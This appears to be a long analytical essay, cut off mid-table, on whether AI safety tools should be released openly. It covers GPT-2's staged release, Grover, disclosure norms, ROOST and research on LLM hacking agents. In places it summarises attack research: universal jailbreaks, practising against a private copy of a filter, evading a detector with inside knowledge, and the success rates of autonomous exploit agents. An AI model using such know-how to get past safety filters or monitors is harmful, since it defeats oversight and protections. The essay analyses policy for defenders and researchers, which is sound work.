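# The dispute over releasing AI safety tools openly, and the defence-dominant framing

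## What is being released, and why two outlooks disagree

AI safety tools are software, models and datasets made to test, filter, inspect, audit or secure AI systems, or to secure other software with AI. The companies, universities and government institutes that build them have to decide how much to publish. This decision is harder than for most software because a safety tool usually contains knowledge about how systems fail, which attackers can also use.

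Suppose a developer has trained a filter that reads prompts sent to a chatbot and blocks those that ask for help with a crime. The filter works well, and small companies that cannot afford to train their own have asked for it. If the developer publishes the weights (the numerical parameters that training produced), those companies can run the filter on their own machines, try it in languages the developer does not speak and report what it misses. Someone who wants to get past the filter can also run it privately and try ten thousand phrasings until one goes through, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published.

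### Kinds of tool and forms of release

The dispute concerns six kinds of tool, of which the filter is one.

- Safeguard classifiers check the inputs or outputs of another model against a policy. An example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI published with open weights in 2025.
- Red-teaming tools attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Microsoft's PyRIT, for instance, automates the sending of hostile prompts and the scoring of the answers.
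- Evaluation and auditing tools measure what a model can do and how it behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a framework for writing and running such tests.
- Interpretability tools expose a model's inner workings. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into features that a person may be able to read.
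- Detectors of AI-made content estimate whether a person or a machine produced a text, image or recording. Grover, a University of Washington model from 2019, both writes fake news and detects it.
- AI systems that find software flaws search code for bugs that an intruder could exploit. Google's Big Sleep is one.

These tools differ in how directly they could help an attacker. A red-teaming tool is attack software that its user has permission to run, and a bug report from Big Sleep is as useful to an attacker as to the programmer who has to fix the bug. Any harm from Gemma Scope would be much less direct.

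A release can also take several forms. The developer of the filter could publish a paper describing the method, and could add the code, the training data or the weights. The developer could instead keep the model and run it as a hosted service that answers queries, or offer gated access, where only vetted users get the tool. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) model when publication helps attackers more than defenders, and point out that each form of release serves different people. Skilled readers can rebuild the code from a good paper, so published code matters most to less skilled readers, while published weights matter most to people who cannot pay for the training.

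A hosted service gives users less information and control than an openly released tool. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, reports that some commercial content filters return a verdict without the probability behind it, so customers cannot compute the standard measures of a filter's accuracy. Customers of a hosted model also have to accept any changes its owner makes.

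### The security mindset and the open-source mindset

Two equally skilled and well-meaning developers can look at the same filter and start with different questions. One asks what a capable adversary would do with it. This habit is the security mindset, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) introduces in *The Security Mindset* with a toy ant farm. The buyer wrote an address on a card that came in the box, and the company mailed the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. Engineers, he writes, think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Another of his examples, from a student blog for a security course at the University of Washington, is a woman who collected her car from a dealership by giving the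 attendant only her last name. Someone with a security mindset would notice that anyone else who knew her name might have been able to take the car.

Several readers objected under the essay that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, distinguished engineers, who ask what a flood or a lightning strike will do to a structure, from security professionals, who ask what an intelligent opponent will do to it on purpose. This distinction matters for AI filters. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 harmful prompts in a random sample may be good engineering, but an opponent will look for the one that gets through and send it again.

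The other developer starts from the open-source mindset, the presumption that publishing code and methods makes them better, more widely used and safer. Its best-known statement comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who studied how volunteers built the Linux operating system over the internet. In *Release Early, Release Often* he coined Linus's Law, named after Linux's creator Linus Torvalds, which says, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Each additional user tests the program in a slightly different way, and each additional co-developer brings different skills, so the chance rises that any given bug will be easy for somebody. Torvalds corrected Raymond on one point, telling him that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who fixes it, and that finding it is harder. Raymond also noticed that contributors select themselves, since anyone who has used the software,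 learned how it works and sent in a plausible fix probably has something to offer.

That selection has no effect on people who send nothing back. Raymond was explaining why Linux had so few bugs, and his argument doesn't include an opponent who finds a flaw and keeps it for later. To apply to security, Linus's Law needs the extra premise that helpful readers will outnumber hostile ones or work faster than them. This premise may hold only for some kinds of tool, but many people in AI accept it as a general rule. François and colleagues recall a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,800 signatories declared that openness is "an antidote not a poison" in AI safety and security.

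### Kerckhoffs's principle

Both sides can appeal to a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a well-designed cipher should need no secret except its key. An army that relies on a hidden design has to replace the whole system once the enemy captures a specimen, instead of just issuing a new key. Schneier (2002) restates the rule in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, writing that if a system is secure only while its design stays secret, the design is part of the key and the owner should guard it like one. Cryptographers dismiss such systems as "security by obscurity".

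Kerckhoffs's rule is that a system should stay secure even if its design is published. The rule doesn't tell designers to publish, and publication doesn't make a weak design strong. Publishing a bad cipher leaves it just as weak and lets more people know how it works. Any improvement has to come from what readers do next, and Schneier names two conditions for it. A large group of people must be able and willing to examine the design, and others on the same side must be building similar systems so that they can learn from the mistakes. Cryptography meets both conditions. In every secretly developed cryptographic system Schneier could think of, outside experts had found flaws once they saw it, including in two designed by the US National Security Agency.

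The conditions do not always hold. He argues that a government gains nothing by publishing the design of a panic button for airline cockpits if no community of professionals exists to criticise it. He would keep missile-guidance algorithms classified because few friendly builders could use them and some enemies could.

For the developer with the filter, Kerckhoffs's principle therefore sets a design goal but doesn't settle whether to release the filter. The goal is a filter that still works when the attacker has a copy. If the filter falls short, its weights are part of the key and must stay secret. If it meets the goal, the developer still has to ask whether outside researchers would examine it and whether other defenders would use it.

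### Matt Blaze and the locksmiths

The two mindsets are shorthand for outlooks, and one person can hold both. Schneier teaches people to think like attackers and usually favours publication. Emmett Shear, a programmer in charge of both building and security at his own company, commented under the 2008 essay that he could do either job but never both on the same day. A person's trade doesn't determine which way they lean either, as a quarrel over door locks showed in 2003.

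Matt Blaze, a computer-security researcher at AT&T Labs, applied the methods of cryptanalysis to the master-keyed locks found in offices, apartment blocks and dormitories. In these buildings, each tenant's key opens one door and a master key opens them all. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) warned that anyone with the key to a single lock could make the master key using a metal file and a few blank keys. The work took little skill and left no evidence. The *New York Times* reported the finding, and locksmiths sent Blaze many angry letters.

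Blaze (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, says most of the letters called him a moron, because everyone already knew the method, and also irresponsible, because it was too dangerous to publish. A few added that it could not work. Blaze joked about the contradiction, but the anger also had a more considered view behind it. Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, reported the prevailing opinion in physical security that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. If that is right, the locksmith should choose the lock, and publishing the method mainly helps burglars.

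Blaze replied that burglars and curious students had been sharing the trick for decades. Customers did not know about it. Lock designs that resist the attack existed but had failed commercially because buyers saw no reason to want them. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2003) sided with Blaze and cited a thief who in 1994 made his own master key to a series of safe-deposit boxes and stole $1.5 million in jewels.

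The theft shows that at least one criminal had the technique before Blaze published. It doesn't show how many more learned it from the newspaper, and neither Blaze nor Schneier offers a count of break-ins before and after. The remedy was also slow, because it had to be carried out one door at a time. Blaze acknowledged, in a passage that Shevlane and Dafoe quote, that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed short of giving up the master-keyed system. His stronger argument is that customers who know the risk, such as landlords, can decide against master keys even if no better lock is on sale.

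### Full and coordinated disclosure

Blaze had applied to locks a custom from computer security, where researchers had argued for years over what to do with a newly found flaw. Full disclosure means publishing the details to everyone at once. Its supporters distrust software makers. Schneier writes that before researchers routinely published flaws, vendors relied on secrecy and did not bother to spend time and money on repairs. Bellovin and Bush (2002) made the same case to internet engineers in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, arguing that hiding a vulnerability makes people less likely to fix it and more likely to exploit it. Opponents could point to SQL Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in January 2003. Its author might never have written it without the public information about the flaw it used.

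Coordinated disclosure (the older name is "responsible disclosure") is the compromise. Whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and the public later, usually after a fix. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry. This approach depends on the maker being able to fix the flaw. It works well for software because, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, a patch often takes only weeks to write and automatic updates then deliver it to users.

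### GPT-2 and Grover

The vocabulary entered AI on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages, and could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It published a technical paper, sampling code and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It also conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to talk.

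In May 2019 OpenAI named the policy staged release and released a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, while sharing larger versions privately with partners working on AI and security. It also published about 250,000 output samples from each model so that others could study detection. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), the public had a 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI planned to release the largest within months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind. It released the full model that November.

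The term, borrowed from software security, fitted OpenAI's delay only loosely. Someone who finds a software flaw and delays disclosing it is waiting for the vendor to patch it, but no vendor could patch the public's habit of trusting fluent text. OpenAI's delay allowed time for discussion and for research on detection, which is a less definite benefit than a patch.

Commentators disagreed immediately. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for release because that side had received so little careful thought. Its author did not claim to know the answer.

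Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, objected to the delay because he did not think such models were dangerous. Later in 2019 his team published a comparable model in full. Shevlane and Dafoe report that by then he acknowledged the dangers and gave them as a reason for openness, because researchers, as in information security, needed access to the tools to expose misuse and guard against it. That he favoured publishing under both views of the danger suggests he started from a presumption in favour of it, though this does not prove his later argument wrong.

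Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went further and rebuilt GPT-2 themselves, then published the result. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that holding back part of a release was therefore futile. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before they publish a flaw, whereas OpenAI was taking several months. The replication showed that two capable students could copy the model once they had OpenAI's paper to work from. It did not show whether a spammer would have taken the trouble, and OpenAI had never claimed that copying was impossible.

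Grover came closest to being a safety tool in the strict sense. Its makers built a fake-news generator to study the threat before it arrived. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that the best existing detectors could tell machine-written news from human-written news with 73% accuracy, while a detector based on Grover reached 92% against Grover's own articles. They concluded that researchers should release strong generators, because Grover itself was the best defence against the fake news it generated. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, also used arguments familiar from software disclosure: attackers could build their own version anyway, defenders need to know the attack, and obscurity does not protect anyone.

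The 92% figure is for unfiltered articles. When the team ran Grover's articles through the detector and discarded those it caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many such examples. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making the detector freely available, since a forger with a copy could filter articles the same way.

In practice, the Grover team also released its work in stages. It published code for building the model and the dataset, but at first gave the largest version's weights only to researchers who asked by email. The team dropped this restriction some months later. Other groups had released large language models by then, and the team saw little harm left to prevent. Zellers did not want every laboratory to keep improvising like this, and *Why We Released Grover* (Zellers, 2019) sketches a system in which the community would study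 the code of a smaller model and reviewers would vote on whether to release the larger model's weights to the public.

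## The case for releasing safety tools openly

The Grover team decided on its own how to release a single model. By 2025, advocates of publishing safety tools had an organised case, with support from a US government agency, a series of expert meetings and a new non-profit. They make five arguments, each of which depends on an assumption that may hold for only some tools.

Advocates of openness also tend to worry about a different source of harm than people with a security mindset do. François and colleagues complain that the debate over open AI concentrates on people who intend harm. They think many of the most pressing risks come from casual abuse, premature deployment and mistakes by well-meaning developers. One of their examples is medical transcription software that has put racial remarks, violent rhetoric and imaginary treatments into patients' records. Better testing might have caught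 those errors, and the tests would not have needed to be secret because no attacker was involved.

### CISA, the Columbia Convening and ROOST

In 2024 two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) compared the dispute over open AI models with an older one over security software. The technology news site The Stack names them as Jack Cable, a technical adviser, and Aeva Black, chief of the agency's open-source security section. They wrote in CISA's *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* that the "general consensus among the security community" is that the benefit of open security tools to defenders outweighs the harm from adversaries using them, and that many adversaries would get the tools anyway.

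The two officials were well placed to know the prevailing opinion, but they cited no survey or study to support it. Their agency also publishes its own tools. In *Open Source Software Must Start with Secure Code*, Cable and Black mention Malcolm, which analyses network traffic logs, and ScubaGear, which checks how an organisation has configured its cloud services. Both would be less useful to an intruder than attack software, so their success is weak evidence about the harder cases.

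The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety brought more than 45 people to San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Columbia University hosted and funded the meeting, and the French government co-sponsored it ahead of an AI summit in Paris. Twelve participants had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists guests from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Hugging Face, alongside academics and a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

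The proceedings, published in June 2025, conclude that openness can make AI safer because outsiders can check systems, developers can fix problems locally and people from more cultures can take part in oversight. François and colleagues also found large gaps in the existing tools. Few tests covered languages other than English or media other than text, and defences were weak against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The participants called for research on public participation, content filters, tools for open systems, AI agents, and harms that current definitions of safety leave out. They reached these conclusions by discussion and by mapping the available tools, and did not compare the harm from open tools with the harm from closed ones.

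The meeting helped to set the priorities of ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, according to its *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025). Its backers include Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations. ROOST aims to build free safety software for organisations of any size and to help them install it. It is starting with tools to detect, review and report child sexual abuse material.

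ROOST's president, Camille François, is also the first author of the convening's proceedings. Mozilla gave a seed grant for the research that led to ROOST (Surman and Bdeir, *ROOST*). The 2023 open letter, the convening and ROOST therefore come largely from one group of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent endorsements would be.

### Outside scrutiny finds flaws

Other people notice mistakes in a filter that its developers did not think to test for. François and colleagues cite Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. Early versions gave higher scores to comments containing words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abusive comments in the training data. Outside researchers later found that the service also rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages.

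Perspective is a hosted service, so those researchers worked without a copy of the model, sending it text and comparing the scores. The case therefore supports giving outsiders some access more clearly than it supports publishing weights. A copy would help outsiders find out why the errors occur, particularly if it came with the training data. CISA warns that, for AI models in general, people who receive weights without the training data have only a limited ability to understand or fix a model's vulnerabilities. Of the 20 content filters that François and colleagues compare, 16 have published weights, but only four of those come with their training data.

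This argument depends on Schneier's condition that capable people will examine the design, and also on someone making the repairs. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) doubt that openness is enough to ensure this, and write that open-weight models are not the cure-all for accountability that enthusiasts claim. According to a summary by the email-security company Paubox, CISA lists transparency among the benefits of open-source software in its July 2026 guidebook, but still tells US agencies to evaluate a project's trustworthiness before they approve it.

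### Small organisations get tools they could not build

Large platforms can pay for their own safety teams, but Surman and Bdeir, writing for Mozilla, say that many start-ups, charities and governments lack even the most basic safety tools. In *Launching ROOST*, François quotes the team at the social network Bluesky, who say that matching the protections of established companies takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars".

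Test data can also be expensive. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published 38,961 attempts by hired testers to make its chatbots say harmful things. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the testers were paid at least $60,000, and that engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. The paper gives this expense as a reason for publishing the data, since some researchers with the skill to collect such data could not afford to.

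This argument assumes that a small organisation can get the software working. At the convening, developers said they lacked guidance on even basic safety problems, and François and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to using filters. ROOST therefore offers hands-on technical help, but a developer who only posts code online usually does not. A company can also serve users with little money without publishing its model, as Google did by offering Perspective free while keeping the model on its own servers.

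### Defenders can inspect, adapt and run the tools themselves

A free service lasts only as long as its owner wants to run it. The chat platform Discord once lost access to Smyte, a supplier of anti-abuse software, and François reports that this strengthened Discord staff's belief in an open alternative. An organisation with its own copy of a filter doesn't face this risk, and it can check messages without sending them to another company.

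An organisation can also change an open filter. Most filters built on language models work in English or a handful of languages and come with a fixed list of forbidden content that may not suit a particular site. Developers told the convening that they wanted to adjust a filter's threshold, write their own policies and add exceptions. François and colleagues describe a Google method that turns a language model into a custom filter with only a few hundred examples. They also suggest running a small, fast filter on live conversations and a slower, more accurate one on stored data. In Columbia University's *New SIPA Initiative Will Expand Access to AI Safety Tools* (2025), the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa says ROOST will let news organisations shape their own online spaces instead of relying on a few dominant platforms.

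The argument depends on the assumption that defenders gain more from this control than attackers gain from practising on a private copy. Participants in the convening did not test that assumption because they concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. They considered simple jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) but largely set aside attacks by "motivated, experienced adversaries".

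### Shared tools prevent duplicated work

Many platforms need the same software, such as a program that compares uploaded images with known abuse material. ROOST argues that it makes no sense for each of them to "reinvent the wheel", and that small companies could spend the money they save on their own services. The saving across all software may be enormous. CISA cites a study from Harvard and the University of Toronto that puts the cost of producing the world's open-source software at $4.15 billion and its value at $8.8 trillion. Most of that software has nothing to do with AI safety, so the figures indicate only what sharing can achieve when it works well.

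François and colleagues found that in 2024, although many AI safety tools were already open, developers were still building similar ones that often did not work together. Datasets also sorted harms into such different categories that anyone combining them had to relabel the examples. The case for open release therefore depends on people agreeing on common formats and somebody maintaining the shared tools. CISA also worries about maintenance, and wants every manufacturer that uses open-source software to contribute to its upkeep. Sharing is risky even when tools are well maintained, because a trick that defeats a popular filter may work on every site that has installed it.

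### Independent researchers can reproduce safety claims

Outsiders cannot easily judge a company's claim that its model resists attack unless they can see the attacks. Anthropic's 2022 data are an example of how publication helps. The company had 324 US crowdworkers attack language models of three sizes, each in four versions with different safety measures. Among the models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack than smaller ones, but the other three versions showed no such trend.

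Ganguli and colleagues then had reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and judge whether each attack had succeeded. The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Since the conversations are public, anyone who distrusts those judgements can apply a different standard. But outsiders can't repeat all of the analysis, because Anthropic didn't release the classifier that scored how harmless the chatbots' answers were.

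The Cybench paper, which introduces a set of hacking tests for language models, gives reproducibility as a reason for releasing the code. It argues that withholding code can prevent anyone from repeating a result, though publishing it does not guarantee that others can (quoted in Happe and Cito, 2025, *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*). This argument assumes that independent researchers have the time and money to repeat the work. It also gives less support to full publication when the material is dangerous, since a few vetted researchers could check the result.

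### How hacking researchers justify publication

Cybench was one of the projects in a wider review by Happe and Cito of TU Wien. They collected 16 papers describing 15 prototypes that use language models for penetration testing, in which an expert attacks a client's systems with permission. They began with survey articles, traced the references back to two early systems, and searched for later papers that cited either one. They labelled the papers separately and discussed any differences.

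Thirteen of the 15 prototypes came with some discussion of ethics, though only one paper mentioned an ethics board. Ten teams released their code. The usual motive was that penetration tests are essential but expensive, so automation would let more organisations have them. The most common further justification, in 60% of cases, was that publication helps defenders prepare for attackers who use AI. Another 20% said their prototype was not yet good enough for real attacks. Two papers each cited evidence that attackers already used language models, the precedent of earlier work and the value of transparency.

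Fifty-three percent of the papers described the sealed environment in which the team ran its tests. Three gave advice on detecting or repairing the damage from such attacks, three more proposed monitoring what the model does, and three discussed regulation. Happe and Cito observe that a sealed environment typically protects the researchers' own machines. It does not restrain someone who downloads the tool later.

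They also found justifications that did not fit the research. For example, Singer and colleagues reported that language models using their system, Incalmo, fully succeeded in attacking five of ten simulated networks and at least partly succeeded in nine. Yet in its ethics section, the team played down the danger on the ground that Incalmo contained only five exploits. The team also said it was temporarily withholding the code because of a pending disclosure, although its simulated networks had no outside owner to warn.

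Another team, Fang and colleagues, withheld its detailed methods and said this was normal practice in cybersecurity. Happe and Cito disagree, because security professionals routinely publish general-purpose attack tools. Fang's team had tried its system on 50 websites and found one real flaw, but could not contact that site's creator, so the reviewers asked how the team had obtained permission for the test. A third team mentioned ethical concerns in its background section but did not return to them.

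The reviewers lean towards release. They regard an AI hacking system as a general tool, unlike an exploit for a single flaw, and recommend that researchers report flaws privately but feel free to publish the tool. They suggest measures such as requiring human approval for destructive actions to address the added danger of autonomous systems. Three of the papers they reviewed were their own, and some of their totals do not add up. They count five papers without released code, but say that three of these printed example prompts and that three papers released neither prompts nor code.

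A larger limitation is that the review measures what researchers say about release and contains no evidence on whether defenders or criminals went on to use the ten published systems. Happe and Cito knew of no academic research on the ethics of open penetration-testing tools, but they relay a summary of a survey by Silic in which practitioners agreed that dual-use technology has both benefits and harms. That finding is weaker than the consensus that CISA reports, because people can agree that a tool has both effects and still disagree about which is greater.

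### Commercial interests and withheld probes

Many of the companies that argue for openness stand to profit from it. Most closed models come with some built-in filtering, while developers who choose an open model often have to find their own filters. Free filters therefore make open models more attractive, including those of Meta and Mistral, whose employees helped write the convening's proceedings. Chris Wright, chief technology officer of the open-source software company Red Hat, calls open collaboration and transparency the "best, fastest, and safest" ways to evolve technology. Cinder, a safety vendor that supports ROOST, says that using ROOST's components will serve its own customers. Sellers of closed tools have the opposite incentive, so neither side's assurances can replace evidence of what happens after a release.

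Advocates of openness also keep some tools private. In 2026 Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, released a scanner that attacks an AI system with ready-made tests called probes and reports how often they succeed. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* argues that keeping the tools private would make the team "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker". The release included 179 community probes covering 35 families of vulnerability, and six more probes from Mozilla's bug bounty, which pays researchers for new attacks. Mozilla reserved nearly 500 probes, based on attacks it had not yet disclosed, for customers of a paid edition.

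Coordinated disclosure could justify part of this decision, since developers need time to fix their models. Mozilla says it will add probes to the free library as it discloses more attacks. In the meantime, customers can buy advance notice, and Mozilla does not mention vetting them in its announcement. Charities that cannot pay have to wait, although advocates of openness cite such organisations as a main reason to publish.

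Anthropic had faced a similar choice in August 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues considered whether to release their red-teaming data. They noted that other researchers could use it to build safety classifiers and study how attacks work. Someone could also use it to train a deliberately harmful model or exploit weaknesses in deployed systems, and journalists might pick out the worst answers and embarrass the company. The team removed conversations that its software flagged as containing personal information. It also consulted academics and representatives of three companies that deployed language models, who generally favoured release. The team decided that the benefits were greater, but admitted that it had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred to discuss the question in a neutral forum.

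## The case for holding safety tools back

Mozilla left nearly 500 probes out of its free scanner, and Anthropic withheld the classifier it had used to score its red-teaming data. People with a security mindset would often withhold more. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that people who expect open AI models to improve the way open-source software does are thinking about bugs, while security experts mainly fear deliberate misuse.

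Wroe is writing about powerful general models, which could do far more damage than most safety tools. But the same worry leads to five arguments for holding back filters, detectors and attack tools.

### A release cannot be recalled

Advocates of restraint prefer to withhold a tool at first because the developer can still publish it later, but can't take it back once other people have copies. OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model, then released it after nine months. The Decoder notes that the feared harms had not appeared by then.

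A tool can also become more dangerous after its release. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent on 15 flaws in practice websites. An agent is a program that lets a language model act through a browser and other software. The agent exploited one flaw with GPT-3.5 and 11 with the newer GPT-4. Some of the teams that Happe and Cito reviewed said their prototypes were not yet good enough for real attacks, but a published prototype may become good enough as soon as somebody connects it to a better model.

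Waiting is better only if delay does little harm and the developer learns something from it. A small platform that goes without a filter for a year may suffer harm that, like a release, cannot be undone.

### An attacker can study a published defence in private

An attacker with a copy of a safety filter can practise against it for months unnoticed. If the filter is hosted, every attempt goes to its owner, who can count the attempts, block the account and use the successful ones to improve the filter. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports a test in which evaders who knew the inner workings of a detector for hidden AI training runs escaped it up to 94% of the time, although hardening the detector against a few evasion methods made others much less effective.

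This argument is strongest when a defence relies on details that an attacker could not work out from outside. A filter that meets Kerckhoffs's standard loses little when an attacker has a copy. The argument also assumes that the owner of a hosted filter watches for repeated attempts.

### A packaged tool helps people who could not have built it

Shevlane and Dafoe describe an extreme case in which exploit code is so easy to run that someone with very little expertise, whom hackers call a "script kiddie", can do damage with it. A paper explaining the same exploit would be of little use to that person.

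Worked-out details made a large difference to the agent that Fang's team built. Using GPT-4 and the same software in both cases, the agent exploited 73% of the flaws when given a detailed prompt and six documents about web attacks, and 13% when given neither.

This argument works only if lack of skill holds many attackers back. Fang's team says that standard software can provide the agent's capabilities in as few as 85 lines of code, so a competent programmer could probably have built something similar. Withholding the package would mainly slow less skilled people, and would make no difference to a criminal who already had an equivalent.

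### Attackers need one success

Fang and colleagues let their agent try each flaw five times and counted a single success as enough, because an intruder who succeeds on the fifth try still gets the data. GPT-4 succeeded in 43% of individual runs but exploited 73% of the flaws at least once. Each run cost about $4. A published list of weaknesses therefore helps attackers more than defenders, since an attacker can use any entry that still works, while a defender has to deal with all of them.

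This problem is severe for AI filters because a single universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in AI Frontiers, reports that one of its writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

The imbalance between attackers and defenders depends on attackers being able to retry easily and on one breach being enough to cause harm. Suspending accounts after several blocked prompts makes retrying harder, and an attacker who gets past one safeguard may still be stopped by another.

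### A defence that everyone copies fails everywhere at once

If a thousand sites install the same filter, a prompt that defeats it on one will probably defeat it on the rest. All thousand operators then have to install the fix, and some will be slow to do so. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly distinguish fixes that one organisation can impose centrally, such as a change to a website's code, from fixes that need action from a large population.

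The argument assumes that copies of a tool stay alike and that their users update slowly. Customisation only partly weakens the first assumption. OpenAI's open classifiers read a policy that each company writes for itself (Fortune, 2025), so two sites may block different things, but the same model interprets both policies. A popular closed filter is also a single point of failure, but its owner can repair it for every customer at once.

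### Patrick Fussell on skill and delay

Patrick Fussell leads adversary simulation at X-Force, IBM's security group, which attacks clients' systems with their permission. His essay, *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, comes from within a community that routinely published its methods. Early hackers traded magazines such as *Phrack*, and later ones shared ready-made attack kits such as Metasploit. In Fussell's account, one person would describe a technique, another would build a tool for it, and a third would work out how to detect it. Newcomers learned the trade this way, and defenders eventually caught up.

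Fussell accepts that criminals and governments used the tools too. Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows computers, was widely used in state-backed intrusions almost immediately after its release. He still thinks sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, provided that people considered their audience and how much they publicised the tools.

He doubts that this balance will last. Six years ago, he writes, an inexperienced attacker who read about a new technique had to study it, set up a practice network and work through the failures, which gave defenders time to prepare. Now any public post, code repository or conference recording can become training data for an AI model that can help the same attacker assemble an attack that once required years of experience.

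Fussell therefore expects the most advanced work to move to invitation-only chats and other vetted groups, while introductory material stays public. He already sees speakers leaving code out of their conference talks and developers giving new tools only to known users. He admits that newcomers will find it harder to enter the field and that security vendors who built their detectors from public research will have to pay for private partnerships. In return, he expects trusted defenders to get more detailed information earlier, and the gap between professionals and everyone else to widen again.

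Fussell offers no measurements, but an experiment by Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) bears on his argument. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, they gave a GPT-4 agent the public descriptions of 15 known flaws in real software. The agent exploited 87% of them, compared with 7% when it had no description. Its successes included nine of the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so it must have been working largely from the descriptions. This supports Fussell's claim that AI shortens the delay, but suggests that his focus on training data is too narrow, because an attacker can give the model a published write-up. Defenders can learn what to patch from the same write-ups, and the experiment did not measure how much AI could speed up patching.

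Fussell also counts it as a gain that attack techniques will stay effective for longer. This helps companies that sell simulated attacks, such as IBM, but the benefit is less clear for defenders outside the trusted circle, who will still fail to detect those techniques when criminals discover them independently.

### Why Fang and colleagues withheld their agents

Fang's team had already left the prompt, the names of the six documents and the detailed steps out of its paper on hacking websites. The paper describes the agent's general design, and the team offered the missing details to researchers on request. Fang and colleagues cited the customs of cybersecurity and said that withholding details gives others time to put protections in place. They judged that the potential downsides of full publication outweighed the benefits.

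In the second paper they gave a request from OpenAI as a further reason. They had shown the company their findings before publication, and it had explicitly asked them not to release the prompts to the public. A third paper from the group, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), withheld both code and prompts and again cited OpenAI's wishes, but conceded that nobody yet knew whether such agents would help attackers or defenders more.

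OpenAI was the closest equivalent to a vendor that could supply a fix, since it could monitor its model or block this use. At the time of the first paper, its public service did neither well enough to stop the agent. But the team's ethics statements set no deadline, as coordinated disclosure usually does. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to produce a patch.

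Happe and Cito would treat these agents like other published testing tools, such as sqlmap, a free program that automates one family of attacks on databases. They make a special case only for command-and-control software, which penetration testers use to run undercover operations inside a network. Sellers of commercial versions such as Cobalt Strike often check a buyer's background, although free alternatives exist. The comparison with sqlmap is fair as far as the code goes, but a person has to choose sqlmap for the job, whereas Fang's agent worked out for itself which kind of attack to try.

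The refusal also made the results harder to check. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, a post that appears on sec.today, a critic pointed out that Fang's team had released no prompts, agent code or model outputs. The team's second paper described the same problem with an agent built by Phuong and colleagues. That agent seemed to perform much worse than the team's own, but they could not tell why because its details were not public.

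### Delayed release, partial publication, gated access and hosted services

People who argue for restraint rarely want total secrecy, as Fang's offer to share on request suggests. They usually choose one of four forms of release, or combine them.

| Form | What people get | What the developer withholds | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The full material, later | Attack details or code, for a set time | Everyone except vendors or chosen partners |
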